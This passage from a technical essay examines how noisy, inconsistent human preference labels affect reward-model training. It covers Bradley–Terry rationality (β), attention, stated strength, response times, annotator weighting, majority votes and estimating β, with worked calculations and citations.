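Researchers can't look up the true gap in quality between two answers to a real question, so they use how strongly a judge says he prefers one as a stand-in. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

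The difference between the two repeat rates is in the direction the argument requires, but it is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If a judge's two answers are independent, these rates imply that he picks his usual favourite in about 85% of the "much better" cases and 71% of the "slightly better" ones. For a judge with β = 1, those frequencies correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have switched to a tie rather than to the other answer.

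*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats the inconsistency as a defect and keeps only the 291 "much better" pairs for its reward model. This makes sense for a model that only has to predict which answer a user prefers. But if errors depend on the gap, the discarded pairs were the ones that could have taught the model which gaps are small.

Overall, the ten participants agreed with themselves 68.0% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum report that different labellers agreed with each other 67% of the time on a shared set of comparisons. The tasks differed and both samples were small, but the similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement between people could come from each person's own inconsistency. Both rates imply an accuracy of about 80%, in line with the 76% to 87% suggested by earlier annotation projects.

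HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators judge each pair, allows a much larger check. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) compared each annotator's judgement with the others', using only pairs on which the others all favoured the same output. The annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when the others' preference was weak, and 100% when it was moderate or strong.

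The 100% covers 3,929 judgements with no dissent, which is hard to believe of human annotators. A rule that removed outlying judgements before the dataset's release could produce this. The scale runs from −3 to 3, and if no two judgements on a pair could be more than two points apart, an annotator could dissent only when all the others had said "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues also warn that their rates apply only where the other annotators agree. The result supports a link between strength and agreement but is a poor guide to how strong that link is.

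*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using stated strength. Annotators agreed less when the AI systems being compared were similar in quality. Restricting the analysis to one good, one middling and one poor system raised their agreement substantially.

### Close differences and hidden differences

A judge may split his choices evenly because two outputs are almost equally good, or because one is much better in a way that he rarely notices. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". For example, a pair is hard because hidden when one answer is correct and the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives both kinds of pair a small reward gap.

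Xing's model gives each pair its own β, which measures how much attention the judge pays to the difference that matters. If p is the chance that he picks output A, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = η + βΔ.

The left side is called the log odds, and η is any default tendency, such as favouring the output shown first. The idea comes from an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort, so β is low where checking takes a lot of effort. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the equation is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

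Varying attention can put outputs in the wrong order even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see why B beats C but have trouble seeing why A beats either. The table uses one of the scales for which he reports this result.

| Pair | True gap | β | Share choosing the better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
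| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If every pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each output ranks the outputs by their average share of wins, which is 64% for B, 60% for A and 26% for C. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so the model puts B first, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking. Labels from a perfect judge, or the majority label on each pair, would have given the right order. The judges' errors do harm here because how often they occur depends more on how visible the differences between outputs are than on how much those differences affect value.

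Xing also proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate reward from attention, however many pairs they cover. Any set of rewards that ranks each compared pair as the majority does will fit the frequencies perfectly, given a suitable β for each pair. The labels then give only the order of the outputs, which a perfect judge would have supplied with fewer labels. If the default tendencies can also vary freely, any rewards will fit. So a noisy judge's labels show the size of reward differences only if we assume that β is constant or varies in a way the learner knows.

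A developer can partly check this assumption by comparing three outputs, as with Thurstone's scale. Given the first and third rows of the table, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that 92% of judges will choose A over C, but only 60% do.

Xing applied this kind of check to Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), using 15,001 votes, excluding ties, on 74 pairs of models drawn from 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, where any cyclic variation is due to chance, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and reached the observed level less than 1% of the time.

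The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model exactly, but the misfit is small. Xing estimates it at about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for chance. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes more effort, but that difference could be due to chance. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall result. Xing adds that pooling votes from different people and prompts can alone create cycles, so the data don't establish attention as the cause.

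The small misfit isn't much reassurance either, because averaging over thousands of prompts could hide large differences in β between individual pairs. The check also misses some biases completely. If judges give familiar formatting a fixed bonus, the bonus adds up correctly around every cycle, and the model includes it in its scores.

### Answers without a settled preference

Sometimes a judge has no real preference but gives an answer because the task requires one. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common in preference data. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers.

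Some annotators scored the same or very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, 20% of the pairs of repeat scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. One PRISM annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

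Some of these inconsistencies harm a reward model more than others. If judges choose at random between two equally good greetings, the model will infer almost no difference in quality, which is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that when a judge weighs different legitimate considerations on different days, choosing A 75% of the time can reasonably count as a weak preference. The reactor scores are more worrying because they changed with the wording. A model that averages them will treat a very dangerous request as moderately dangerous.

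The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators was also more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and leniency may arise partly because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. If that doesn't fully explain it, a developer who recruits noisier judges may also recruit more lenient ones, and the reward model will then learn different values as well as different gap sizes.

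### What people compare

A judge with steady preferences may still be comparing something other than what the learner assumes. In robotics, learners usually assume that people compare the total reward earned in two clips of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The participants watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van gained $50 for reaching its destination, and lost $50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. The researchers had taught the participants these values, so the researchers knew the true reward in every clip.

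The alternative they tested is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another scrapes a wall but avoids a crash. The first car has the higher reward so far, but the second has lower regret, and most people would probably prefer its driving.

Regret predicted the participants' choices better than total reward did, with an average logistic loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects. A learner that considers only total reward would count many of these choices as errors, and would then misjudge the gaps because it infers them from how often those errors occur.

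Whether a learner needs errors also depends on what people compare. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. A perfect judge who compares earned reward prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss. This holds whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the risk is worth taking only if the prize is 11. A perfect judge who compares regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

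Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free preferences always reveal the best behaviour if judges compare regret, which measures how far decisions fall short of the best ones. The noisy judge's advantage therefore depends partly on judges comparing results rather than the quality of decisions. But judges can compare regret only if they can recognise good decisions, which is more difficult in harder tasks.

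### Asking what an improvement is worth

If judges can say how much better one output is, a developer doesn't have to infer the difference from their mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, asking for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse. The labellers said naming a price made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer.

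In theory, the extra information far outweighs the extra time. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge perceives the true gap plus a random error, and reports the perceived gap instead of only its direction. The Fisher information in the report is β²/3, whatever the size of the gap. The table compares this with the information in an ordinary label when the gap is 1. The last column includes a second error, made when the judge turns the perception into a number, with a standard deviation equal to the gap.

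| β | Label only | Exact report of the perceived gap | Report with added error (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 21 | 0.95 |

When judges report how strongly they prefer an answer, less noisy judges always provide more information, even if the reports are quite inaccurate. This is not true of ordinary labels. Asking for strength adds little when the judge is noisy, but it takes a near-perfect judge from almost useless to the best of the four judges.

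It is less clear whether real payments behave like this. Whitfill and Slocum used versions of direct preference optimisation to train one language model on the payments and another on ordinary labels. On held-out pairs, the model trained on payments had 55.92% lower squared error in predicting payments. They argue that the two models' errors would have been similar if the payments had been pure noise.

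But training on payments would probably reduce this error even if the payments were noise. If the ordinary model's predicted gaps are as spread out as the payments but unrelated to them, its squared error will be twice that of a model that predicts zero for every pair. A model trained on meaningless payments would learn to predict values near zero, and so cut the error by about half. This explanation is a serious possibility because both models favoured the preferred response on only about 51% of held-out pairs. The 55.92% figure is therefore weak evidence that the payments taught the model about the size of the gaps.

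A small experiment gives better support. The labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then overall. Training on their payments selected the model they preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary labels. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments was right 92% of the time and training on labels 33%. These percentages overlap because both methods count as right when the labeller liked the models equally. The experiment tests the trade-offs between prompts that ordinary labels don't settle.

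In a larger simulation, training on strength achieved 50% more reward than training on labels. The strength method received the exact reward gaps from a simulated judge, while the label method received only the signs of those gaps, without errors. Error-free labels reveal the least about the size of the gaps, and the simulation doesn't compare stated strength with a noisy judge's labels.

With real payments and full-scale training, the gains were smaller and less certain. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted held-out pairs by payment, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred response 56.7% of the time, against 52.8% for the other model. It did slightly better on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of comparisons and the other model won 3.8%.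 But the payment-trained model's unweighted accuracy ranged from 34% to 65% depending on one training setting, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

### Do payments answer the spelling objection?

Whitfill and Slocum argue for asking about strength because a spelling fix and a medical correction would both win nearly 100% of comparisons. In Xing's terms, the spelling fix has a small gap and a very high β. A payment could separate the two because a judge can see the spelling error clearly and still consider fixing it worth only a few cents.

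The examples they print don't test this. In the high-payment example, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". In the low-payment example, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately. Judges would almost all agree on the first pair and probably split on the second, so choice frequencies would rank the two pairs in the same order as the payments. A test needs pairs on which nearly everyone agrees but the payments differ widely. It also needs several judges per pair, and each pair in their training data has only one.

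Payments also contain errors. The labellers never had to spend the money, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor does no harm, because the researchers divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, but exaggerating only the important ones would distort the gaps. The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess a conventional price. In part of the dataset, the labellers measured improvements against a reference improvement instead of in money.

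The most serious limitation is that judges can only price what they notice. A judge who overlooks a dangerous medical error will offer nothing to fix it. Payments can therefore correct for obvious but unimportant differences without revealing important ones that are hard to see.

### Graded ratings

An easier way to ask about strength is to use a scale with levels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Each boundary between levels sets a margin that A must exceed to get the higher rating. A judge who says "slightly better" is saying that A beats B, but not by enough to count as "much better". Even a perfect judge's ratings then reveal something about the size of the difference.

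How much strength ratings reveal depends on where the judge draws the boundary between "slightly better" and "much better". For a gap of 1, an ordinary label from a β = 4 judge carries 0.28 units of Fisher information. If he also rates strength, and the learner knows that his boundary is at 1, a rating carries 4.1 units. If the boundary is at 2, a rating carries only about 0.56, because he will nearly always say "slightly better". With more levels, a boundary is more likely to fall near the gap.

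People use scales differently, however. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the two extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings also agreed more with the group's when they chose between pairs than when they scored items one at a time. Asking judges how much better one output is than another keeps the advantage of a direct comparison, but they may still differ on what "much better" means.

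Afsharrad and colleagues compared their main method, which learns the boundaries from the data, with three common ways of using graded labels, on two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. Their method beat all three alternatives in 7 of the 12 combinations, a modest advantage. Its advantage in predicting strength was clearer. It matched the annotator's exact level for 30% of new pairs, compared with 16% for the best alternative. It learns one set of boundaries for all annotators, so it doesn't correct for each annotator's habits.

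Khorasani and colleagues use graded labels in direct preference optimisation. Their method requires a larger gap between two responses when the annotator's preference is stronger, and learns a noise level for each type of prompt. On two sets of prompts, a reward model rated responses from a model trained this way above those from ordinary training in 68% and 65% of cases. Some of this gain may come from a separate adjustment for response length.

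Their theory shows that known strengths can separate noise from reward only if a prompt has at least two comparisons and no set of fixed bonuses to the responses could explain those strengths. Most prompts in their data have a single pair, so the method has to pool prompts with similar features, and they don't claim that it recovers the annotators' true noise.

### Response times

A developer can also learn how strong a preference is without asking, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which a judge gathers evidence bit by bit until the total reaches a limit on one side or the other, then chooses that side. The total moves at random but drifts towards the better output, at a speed equal to the reward gap.

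Li and colleagues applied this model to preference learning in 2024, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) builds on their work. With the limits at −1/2 and 1/2, as in that paper, the judge picks the better output with probability σ(Δ), exactly like a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1. The average finishing point also equals the gap multiplied by the average time, so

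Δ = (average finishing point) / (average time).

Choices determine the average finishing point, so a learner with both choices and times can calculate the gap directly. The table shows why the times are useful.

| Gap | Picks the better output | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

As the gap grows from 0.5 to 1, the choices change a lot but response times hardly change. From 4 to 8, the choices have saturated, but the average response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful on wide gaps, where a sharp judge's labels carry almost no information about the gap's size.

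The tilted-bars experiment that Xing reanalyses fits this account fairly well. With the participants' pooled β, the model reproduces their average response times on both ties and the widest gaps, if seeing the bars and pressing the key took about 0.4 seconds of each response. But this is not a strict test, because it matches only two averages and has one adjustable number. Judging the angle of a bar is also much simpler than judging an essay.

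With text, the time also depends on how much there is to read and how fast the judge reads. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing times only within groups, such as comparisons by the same person. Within each group, the method assumes only that a faster answer means a stronger preference, and trains the reward model to give those pairs wider reward gaps. The paper also measures how closely the sizes of the learned gaps match the true ones, whether or not the model has the order right. The experiments that trained reward models on noisy labels lacked a measure like this.

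In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated both the choices and the response times, so the result shows that response times would help if people behaved as the models assume. Two other papers, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), develop the same approach, the second for people whose preferences differ.

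People who compare texts may be slow because they are careful or because they are undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses they were judging. Those who agreed with one another were more likely to have reread the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. Rereading suggests care and going back and forth suggests indecision, but both take time, so a learner that infers the strength of a preference from total time alone would count a careful judge's clear preference as a weak one. Recording what judges looked at, as well as for how long, could help distinguish the two.

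## Hiring, assigning and weighting annotators

Collecting strength ratings or response times requires changing how judges work, and many developers still train on plain labels. Anyone who buys plain labels must decide whom to hire, which pairs to give them and how much weight to give each answer. The advice on these decisions rests mostly on calculation. Experiments have mainly tested the advice to estimate how noisy people are instead of assuming a value.

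### What a dollar buys

Suppose a judge with β = 8 charges $10 a label and a judge with β = 2 charges $1. Both prices are within the range Lambert gives for human labels. The information about the gap that each dollar buys is the Fisher information in a label divided by the label's price.

| Gap | β = 2 at $1 | β = 8 at $10 | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.37 | β = 8, by 1.4 times |
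| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.11 | β = 2, by 7 times |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.002 | β = 2, by about 200 times |

The two judges are equally good value at a gap of about 0.185, where the expensive one picks the better output 81% of the time and the cheap one 59%. To measure a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, a developer would have to pay the cheap judge at least $238 or the expensive one about $47,000. To measure a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, the cheap judge would cost about $400 and the expensive one about $290.

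Close pairs should therefore go to sharp judges and the rest to ordinary ones. A first reward model, trained on cheap labels, can roughly estimate the gaps. If the gaps between random outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 15% of pairs are closer than 0.185. When the estimate is uncertain, an ordinary judge is the safer choice, because giving a close pair to an ordinary judge wastes a little money, while giving a wide pair to a sharp one wastes nearly all the money spent on it. If the developer doesn't sort the pairs, ordinary judges provide about 16 times as much information per dollar about the overall scale of the gaps as sharp ones do.

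The comparison changes if the developer only needs to know which output is better. Ten dollars buys one label from the sharp judge or ten from the cheap one. At a gap of 1, the single label is wrong 0.03% of the time and the majority of the ten is wrong 0.2% of the time, so either is accurate enough. At a gap of 0.1, the single label is wrong 31% of the time and the majority 38%.

Careless or biased judges are still poor hires. Suppose distraction makes a judge with β = 8 record the wrong answer 12% of the time. At a gap of 1 he makes as many errors as a careful judge with β = 2, but his label carries about a ten-thousandth as much information about the gap, because his errors are just as common when the gap is 2. Now suppose the cheap judge treats longer answers as worth an extra 0.5. Then 238 of his labels will give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 that is wrong by 0.5, and more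 labels won't reduce that error.

The calculation also assumes that each judge has the same β for every pair. But a crowd worker may miss a medical error that a doctor sees at once, and so have a β of 0.1 on that pair even if his β is 2 elsewhere. At a gap of 1, a label from a doctor with β = 2 carries about 170 times as much information as the crowd worker's, so the doctor is worth hiring at ten times the price. Experts are worth paying for when crowd workers would struggle to see the difference, even if it is large.

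### How much one label should count

The Bradley–Terry formula determines how strongly a label should move the estimate of a gap. Let y be 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if he picks B. The logarithm of the probability of his answer is

y · ln σ(βΔ) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − σ(βΔ)).

The slope of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and the slope of ln(1 − σ(t)) is −σ(t). Multiplying by β, because t = βΔ, and adding the two parts gives the label's gradient with respect to the gap:

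β(y − σ(βΔ)).

The gradient is β times the difference between the judge's choice and the model's prediction. Its average square is β²q(1 − q), the Fisher information. The table shows the gradient for two judges when the model already scores A higher.

| Model's current gap | β | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | +0.90 | −1.10 |
| 0.1 | 8 | +2.48 | −5.52 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
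| 1 | 8 | +0.003 | −8.00 |

On the close pair, the sharp judge's choice moves the estimate more than the other judge's, whichever output he picks. On the easy pair, his agreement barely moves the estimate, but his disagreement has the largest effect in the table. One disagreement cancels e^(βΔ) agreements. When the gap Δ is 1, that is about 7 agreements for β = 2 and about 3,000 for β = 8.

A developer who wants these weights must put each judge's β inside σ. If the developer instead multiplied the judge's ordinary loss by β, the model would still match its scores to the judge's choice frequencies as if β were 1, so a judge with β = 8 would lead it to a score gap of 8 where the true gap is 1.

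The large entry for disagreement is correct if the judge really errs only 3 times in 10,000. Unmodeled slips distort the estimates from a sharp judge most. Suppose 1% of answers are slips and the number of labels is unlimited. For a pair whose gap is 1, the model estimates 0.96 from the β = 2 judge and 0.57 from the β = 8 judge. For a pair whose gap is 2, it estimates 1.78 from the β = 2 judge and still 0.57 from the β = 8 judge.

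Building the slips into the loss corrects this. If ε is the lapse rate, the chance that the recorded answer is the opposite of the one the judge meant, then

P(judge picks A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(βΔ).

Writing P for this probability and q for σ(βΔ), the gradient becomes

β(y − P) · (1 − 2ε)q(1 − q) / [P(1 − P)].

With ε = 1%, the gradient from a contradictory answer at a gap of 1 shrinks from −8 to −0.25 for the β = 8 judge, but only from −1.76 to −1.62 for the β = 2 judge. On the close pair, the β = 8 judge's gradient is −5.34, almost the same as before.

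The correction removes the distortion, but it can't restore the information lost to slips. If both judges slip 1% of the time, the cheap judge's advantage per dollar at a gap of 1 grows from about 200-fold to more than 5,000-fold.

A developer can estimate ε by mixing in pairs that nobody could honestly get wrong, such as a good answer and gibberish. With 500 such checks and a true rate of 1%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it makes sense to pool checks across judges. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) instead presents an algorithm that alternates between inferring the true order of the objects and estimating each annotator's probability of flipping an answer. In an extended version, that probability can vary with the pair, so it can cover honest misjudgements as well as slips.

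### Majority votes and agreement filters

Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority answer. With five β = 2 judges and a gap of 1, each judge is right 88% of the time and the majority is right 98.6% of the time. But the five separate labels together carry 2.10 units of information about the size of the gap, while the majority label carries 0.35, less than the 0.42 in a single judge's label.

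The majority label loses more information as the gap widens. With five judges at β = 2, it keeps 69% of the information in their separate labels at a gap of 0.1, 17% at a gap of 1 and 0.5% at a gap of 2. A model that treats the majority label as one judge's answer will also overestimate the gap. At a gap of 1, the majority is right 98.6% of the time, but a single judge would be that accurate only at a gap of about 2.1, which is what the model would estimate. If the judges are equally sharp, recording the vote as 4 to 1 or 3 to 2 avoids both problems, because the count contains all the information about the gap that the separate labels do.

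Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether to record a yes-or-no verdict or the percentage of annotators who gave each answer depends on the annotators' role. They may stand in for the designers, provide evidence, or have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks a binary verdict is usually enough when annotators stand in for designers or judge objective facts, since disagreement is then noise. When their answers are evidence of what a community thinks, the developer should keep the percentage, because the aim is to estimate how opinion divides. The distinction is useful, but Coyne is too willing to discard the percentage in the first two cases. If noise depends on the gap in quality between two outputs, the percentage is informative even when everyone agrees about what makes an output good.

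Agreement filters can have the same effect as a majority vote. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared its public dataset. Three to five annotators rated each pair on the scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This explains why Khorasani and colleagues found no dissent among thousands of judgements in the same data.

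Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −1. The average is 0.6, which rounds to "slightly better". The filter keeps only the three closest ratings, 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.7 and round to "better". It has turned a divided panel into a clear preference. If the labels recorded only direction, the closest three of five would always be identical, and the filter would amount to a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also leave ties out of reward-model training, so the model can't learn from them that some gaps are near zero. They report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and credit recruitment, quality control and the filter together. The figure therefore can't show how much the annotators agreed before filtering.

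Removing a judge does less harm than removing individual answers. If a developer drops a judge for doing poorly on separate test questions, the remaining judges' labels still contain the natural errors that keep the estimated reward gaps from growing too wide.

Coyne recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices in 2022. OpenAI generally turned away annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, an annotator had to be right 81% of the time to pass. An annotator who is right on 78% of random pairs would fail, even though his labels are almost ideal for learning the scale. Anthropic banned a few very poor annotators but otherwise didn't filter by agreement, and hoped that a larger and more varied set of labels would make up for the errors. The calculations favour Anthropic's choice for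 learning the size of the gaps between outputs, but they don't settle which choice was better for learning the order of outputs, because that depends on how many more labels the money saved on checking could buy.

Any agreement test also passes people who share a bias with the other annotators or with the researchers.

### Estimating a judge's β

All of these weights require β, which nobody can observe directly. Freedman and colleagues propose asking every judge about the same pair many times. If a judge picks the better output with frequency p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) equals the judge's β multiplied by the gap. This value is 1 for a judge who picks the better output 73% of the time and 2 for one who picks it 88% of the time, so the second judge's β is twice the first's, whatever the gap is. A developer who knows the gap can divide by it to get β itself.

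They tested the method on two simulated judges with β of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the estimates so that the larger was always 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. It implies a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish a very noisy judge from a good one but far too large for measuring gaps with the noisier judge. An estimate of 0.25 for a β of 0.01 would make every gap 25 times too small.

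More precise estimates need a lot of labels. The best pair for measuring a judge's β is again one the judge gets right 92% of the time, and even with that pair, it takes 228 answers to get the standard error down to 10%. No single pair suits every judge. If the gap is 1, the same precision takes about 1,700 answers from a judge with β = 0.5 and 4,700 from one with β = 8. People also remember their earlier answers, so a developer would need many pairs with known gaps instead of one.

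Real projects collect fewer labels per person than that. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators, which works out at roughly 20 to 30 labels each. With 25 labels on ideal pairs, the standard error of an annotator's β is at least 30%.

Partial pooling helps with such small samples by moving each person's estimate towards the group's average. Suppose the average β is 2, true values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from one judge's labels alone is 4, with a standard error of 1. The pooled estimate for that judge is 2.4. *PEBS* (2026) uses this kind of shrinkage to correct for differences in how annotators use a scale from 0 to 100.

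#### Estimating β and the rewards together

A learner can also estimate β from ordinary labels while it learns the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models β as a weighted sum of an annotator's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Its algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward weights with every annotator's β fixed, using the gradient derived above, and adjusting the weights that determine β with the reward fixed. Each step is easy on its own because its loss has no local minima worse than the global one, but the combined loss can have them, so the paper's guarantee requires a starting point close enough to the true weights.

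Labels determine only the product of β and the gap, so Liu, Lu and Sun set the unit by fixing the weight of one characteristic in advance.

Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 comparisons they built from the ratings of 1,500 people in PRISM. Annotators who were somewhat familiar with language models had a β about 0.20 higher than the baseline group, those unsure whether they had used one directly were 0.08 lower, and fluent English made a difference of only 0.01. People aged 55 to 64 were 0.28 higher than their baseline group. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret higher values as greater rationality or expertise. But their model assumes one reward for everyone, so a person with unusual tastes looks noisy even if their choices are consistent. With about 28 comparisons per person, it's hard to separate the two explanations. Freedman and colleagues warn that if estimates of β correlate with seniority,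 education or cultural background, a system that relies on those estimates may stop asking some groups.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that gives each crowd worker a quality score η between 0 and 1. With probability η, the worker gives the answer a Bradley–Terry judge would give, and otherwise gives the opposite. At η = 0.5, the worker's labels carry no information. Substituting ε = 1 − η gives the lapse-rate formula, so Crowd-BT describes workers who differ in how often they flip their answers at random. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models that give each annotator a separate precision, which plays the role of β.

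The two kinds of model disagree most about easy pairs, so a developer should check each group's accuracy on those pairs before choosing a model. A model with both a β and a lapse rate for each judge covers both cases, if there are enough labels to fit it.

A developer who has only agreement figures can estimate the annotators' average error rate. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, shows how to do this for any number of categories, and for majority votes as well as single labels. For two equally common answers, the method is the same calculation that turned agreement rates of about 68% into an accuracy of 80%. It assumes that all annotators err at the same rate and that their errors are independent given the true answer.

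Preference labels violate the second assumption, because everyone makes more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time on half the pairs and 98% on the other half, an average of 76.5%. Two of them will agree on 73% of pairs, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 84%. The accuracies of 76% to 87% implied by disagreement rates in annotation projects are therefore probably a little too high.

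### The danger of assuming too high a β

Overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues show this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where a learner infers the reward for each colour of tile on a ten-by-ten grid. It learns from simulated people who steer across the grid, compare two routes, or stop a robot partway along its route. When the people were very noisy, a learner that assumed β = 1 chose much worse routes than one that first estimated β. The learner that estimated β did about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were less noisy than the learner assumed, its routes were only slightly worse.

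A learner that assumes a high β treats errors as strong evidence about the reward. If a person never errs, the true reward fits his choices as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. If he does err, the true reward becomes less plausible as the assumed β rises. Suppose he picks the worse of two routes whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward, the learner gives that choice a probability of 27% if it assumes β = 1, 12% if it assumes β = 2 and 0.03% if it assumes β = 8. At β = 8, it will reject the true reward in favor of almost any alternative that makes the choice look sensible.

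Estimating β also helped with some consistent biases. When simulated people both neglected later rewards and overweighted the best moments, the default learner lost 0.37 of the achievable reward (its regret). Estimating β lowered this to 0.11, and fully modeling both biases lowered it to 0.05. Estimating β made no difference when people were too optimistic about their chances.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards that the researchers showed them. The learner estimated β from four of the rewards and was tested on the fifth, for a total of 35 trials.

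| Feedback | Did estimating β improve on β = 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Yes, by the most | 0.0001 |

Demonstrations were hard to give because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person did nothing. The screen showed both routes and how long each spent on every colour, so comparisons were easy and people made few mistakes. The gain was largest when the learner could choose what to ask for, because a learner that models demonstrations as unreliable can ask for comparisons instead.

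The result without a significant gain is the one that applies to preference labels. It doesn't show that β is unimportant for comparisons in general, since comparing two essays is much harder than adding up coloured tiles. The p-values also warrant some caution because each person's five trials are unlikely to be independent.

Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't estimate β well to err on the low side. This is good advice for choosing the best behaviour, which is what regret measures, but it is less safe for learning how much better one behaviour is than another. When they measured the error in the rewards themselves, underestimating β made the results worse. If the data are all comparisons from one judge, assuming half the true β doubles every estimated difference in reward.

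A single β per judge may still be too simple. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) surveys methods that vary β with the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the task's estimated difficulty, which some methods infer from clicks and time spent. These methods could help with differences that are hard to see, provided the developer has some evidence of difficulty besides the labels.

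### How developers choose annotators now

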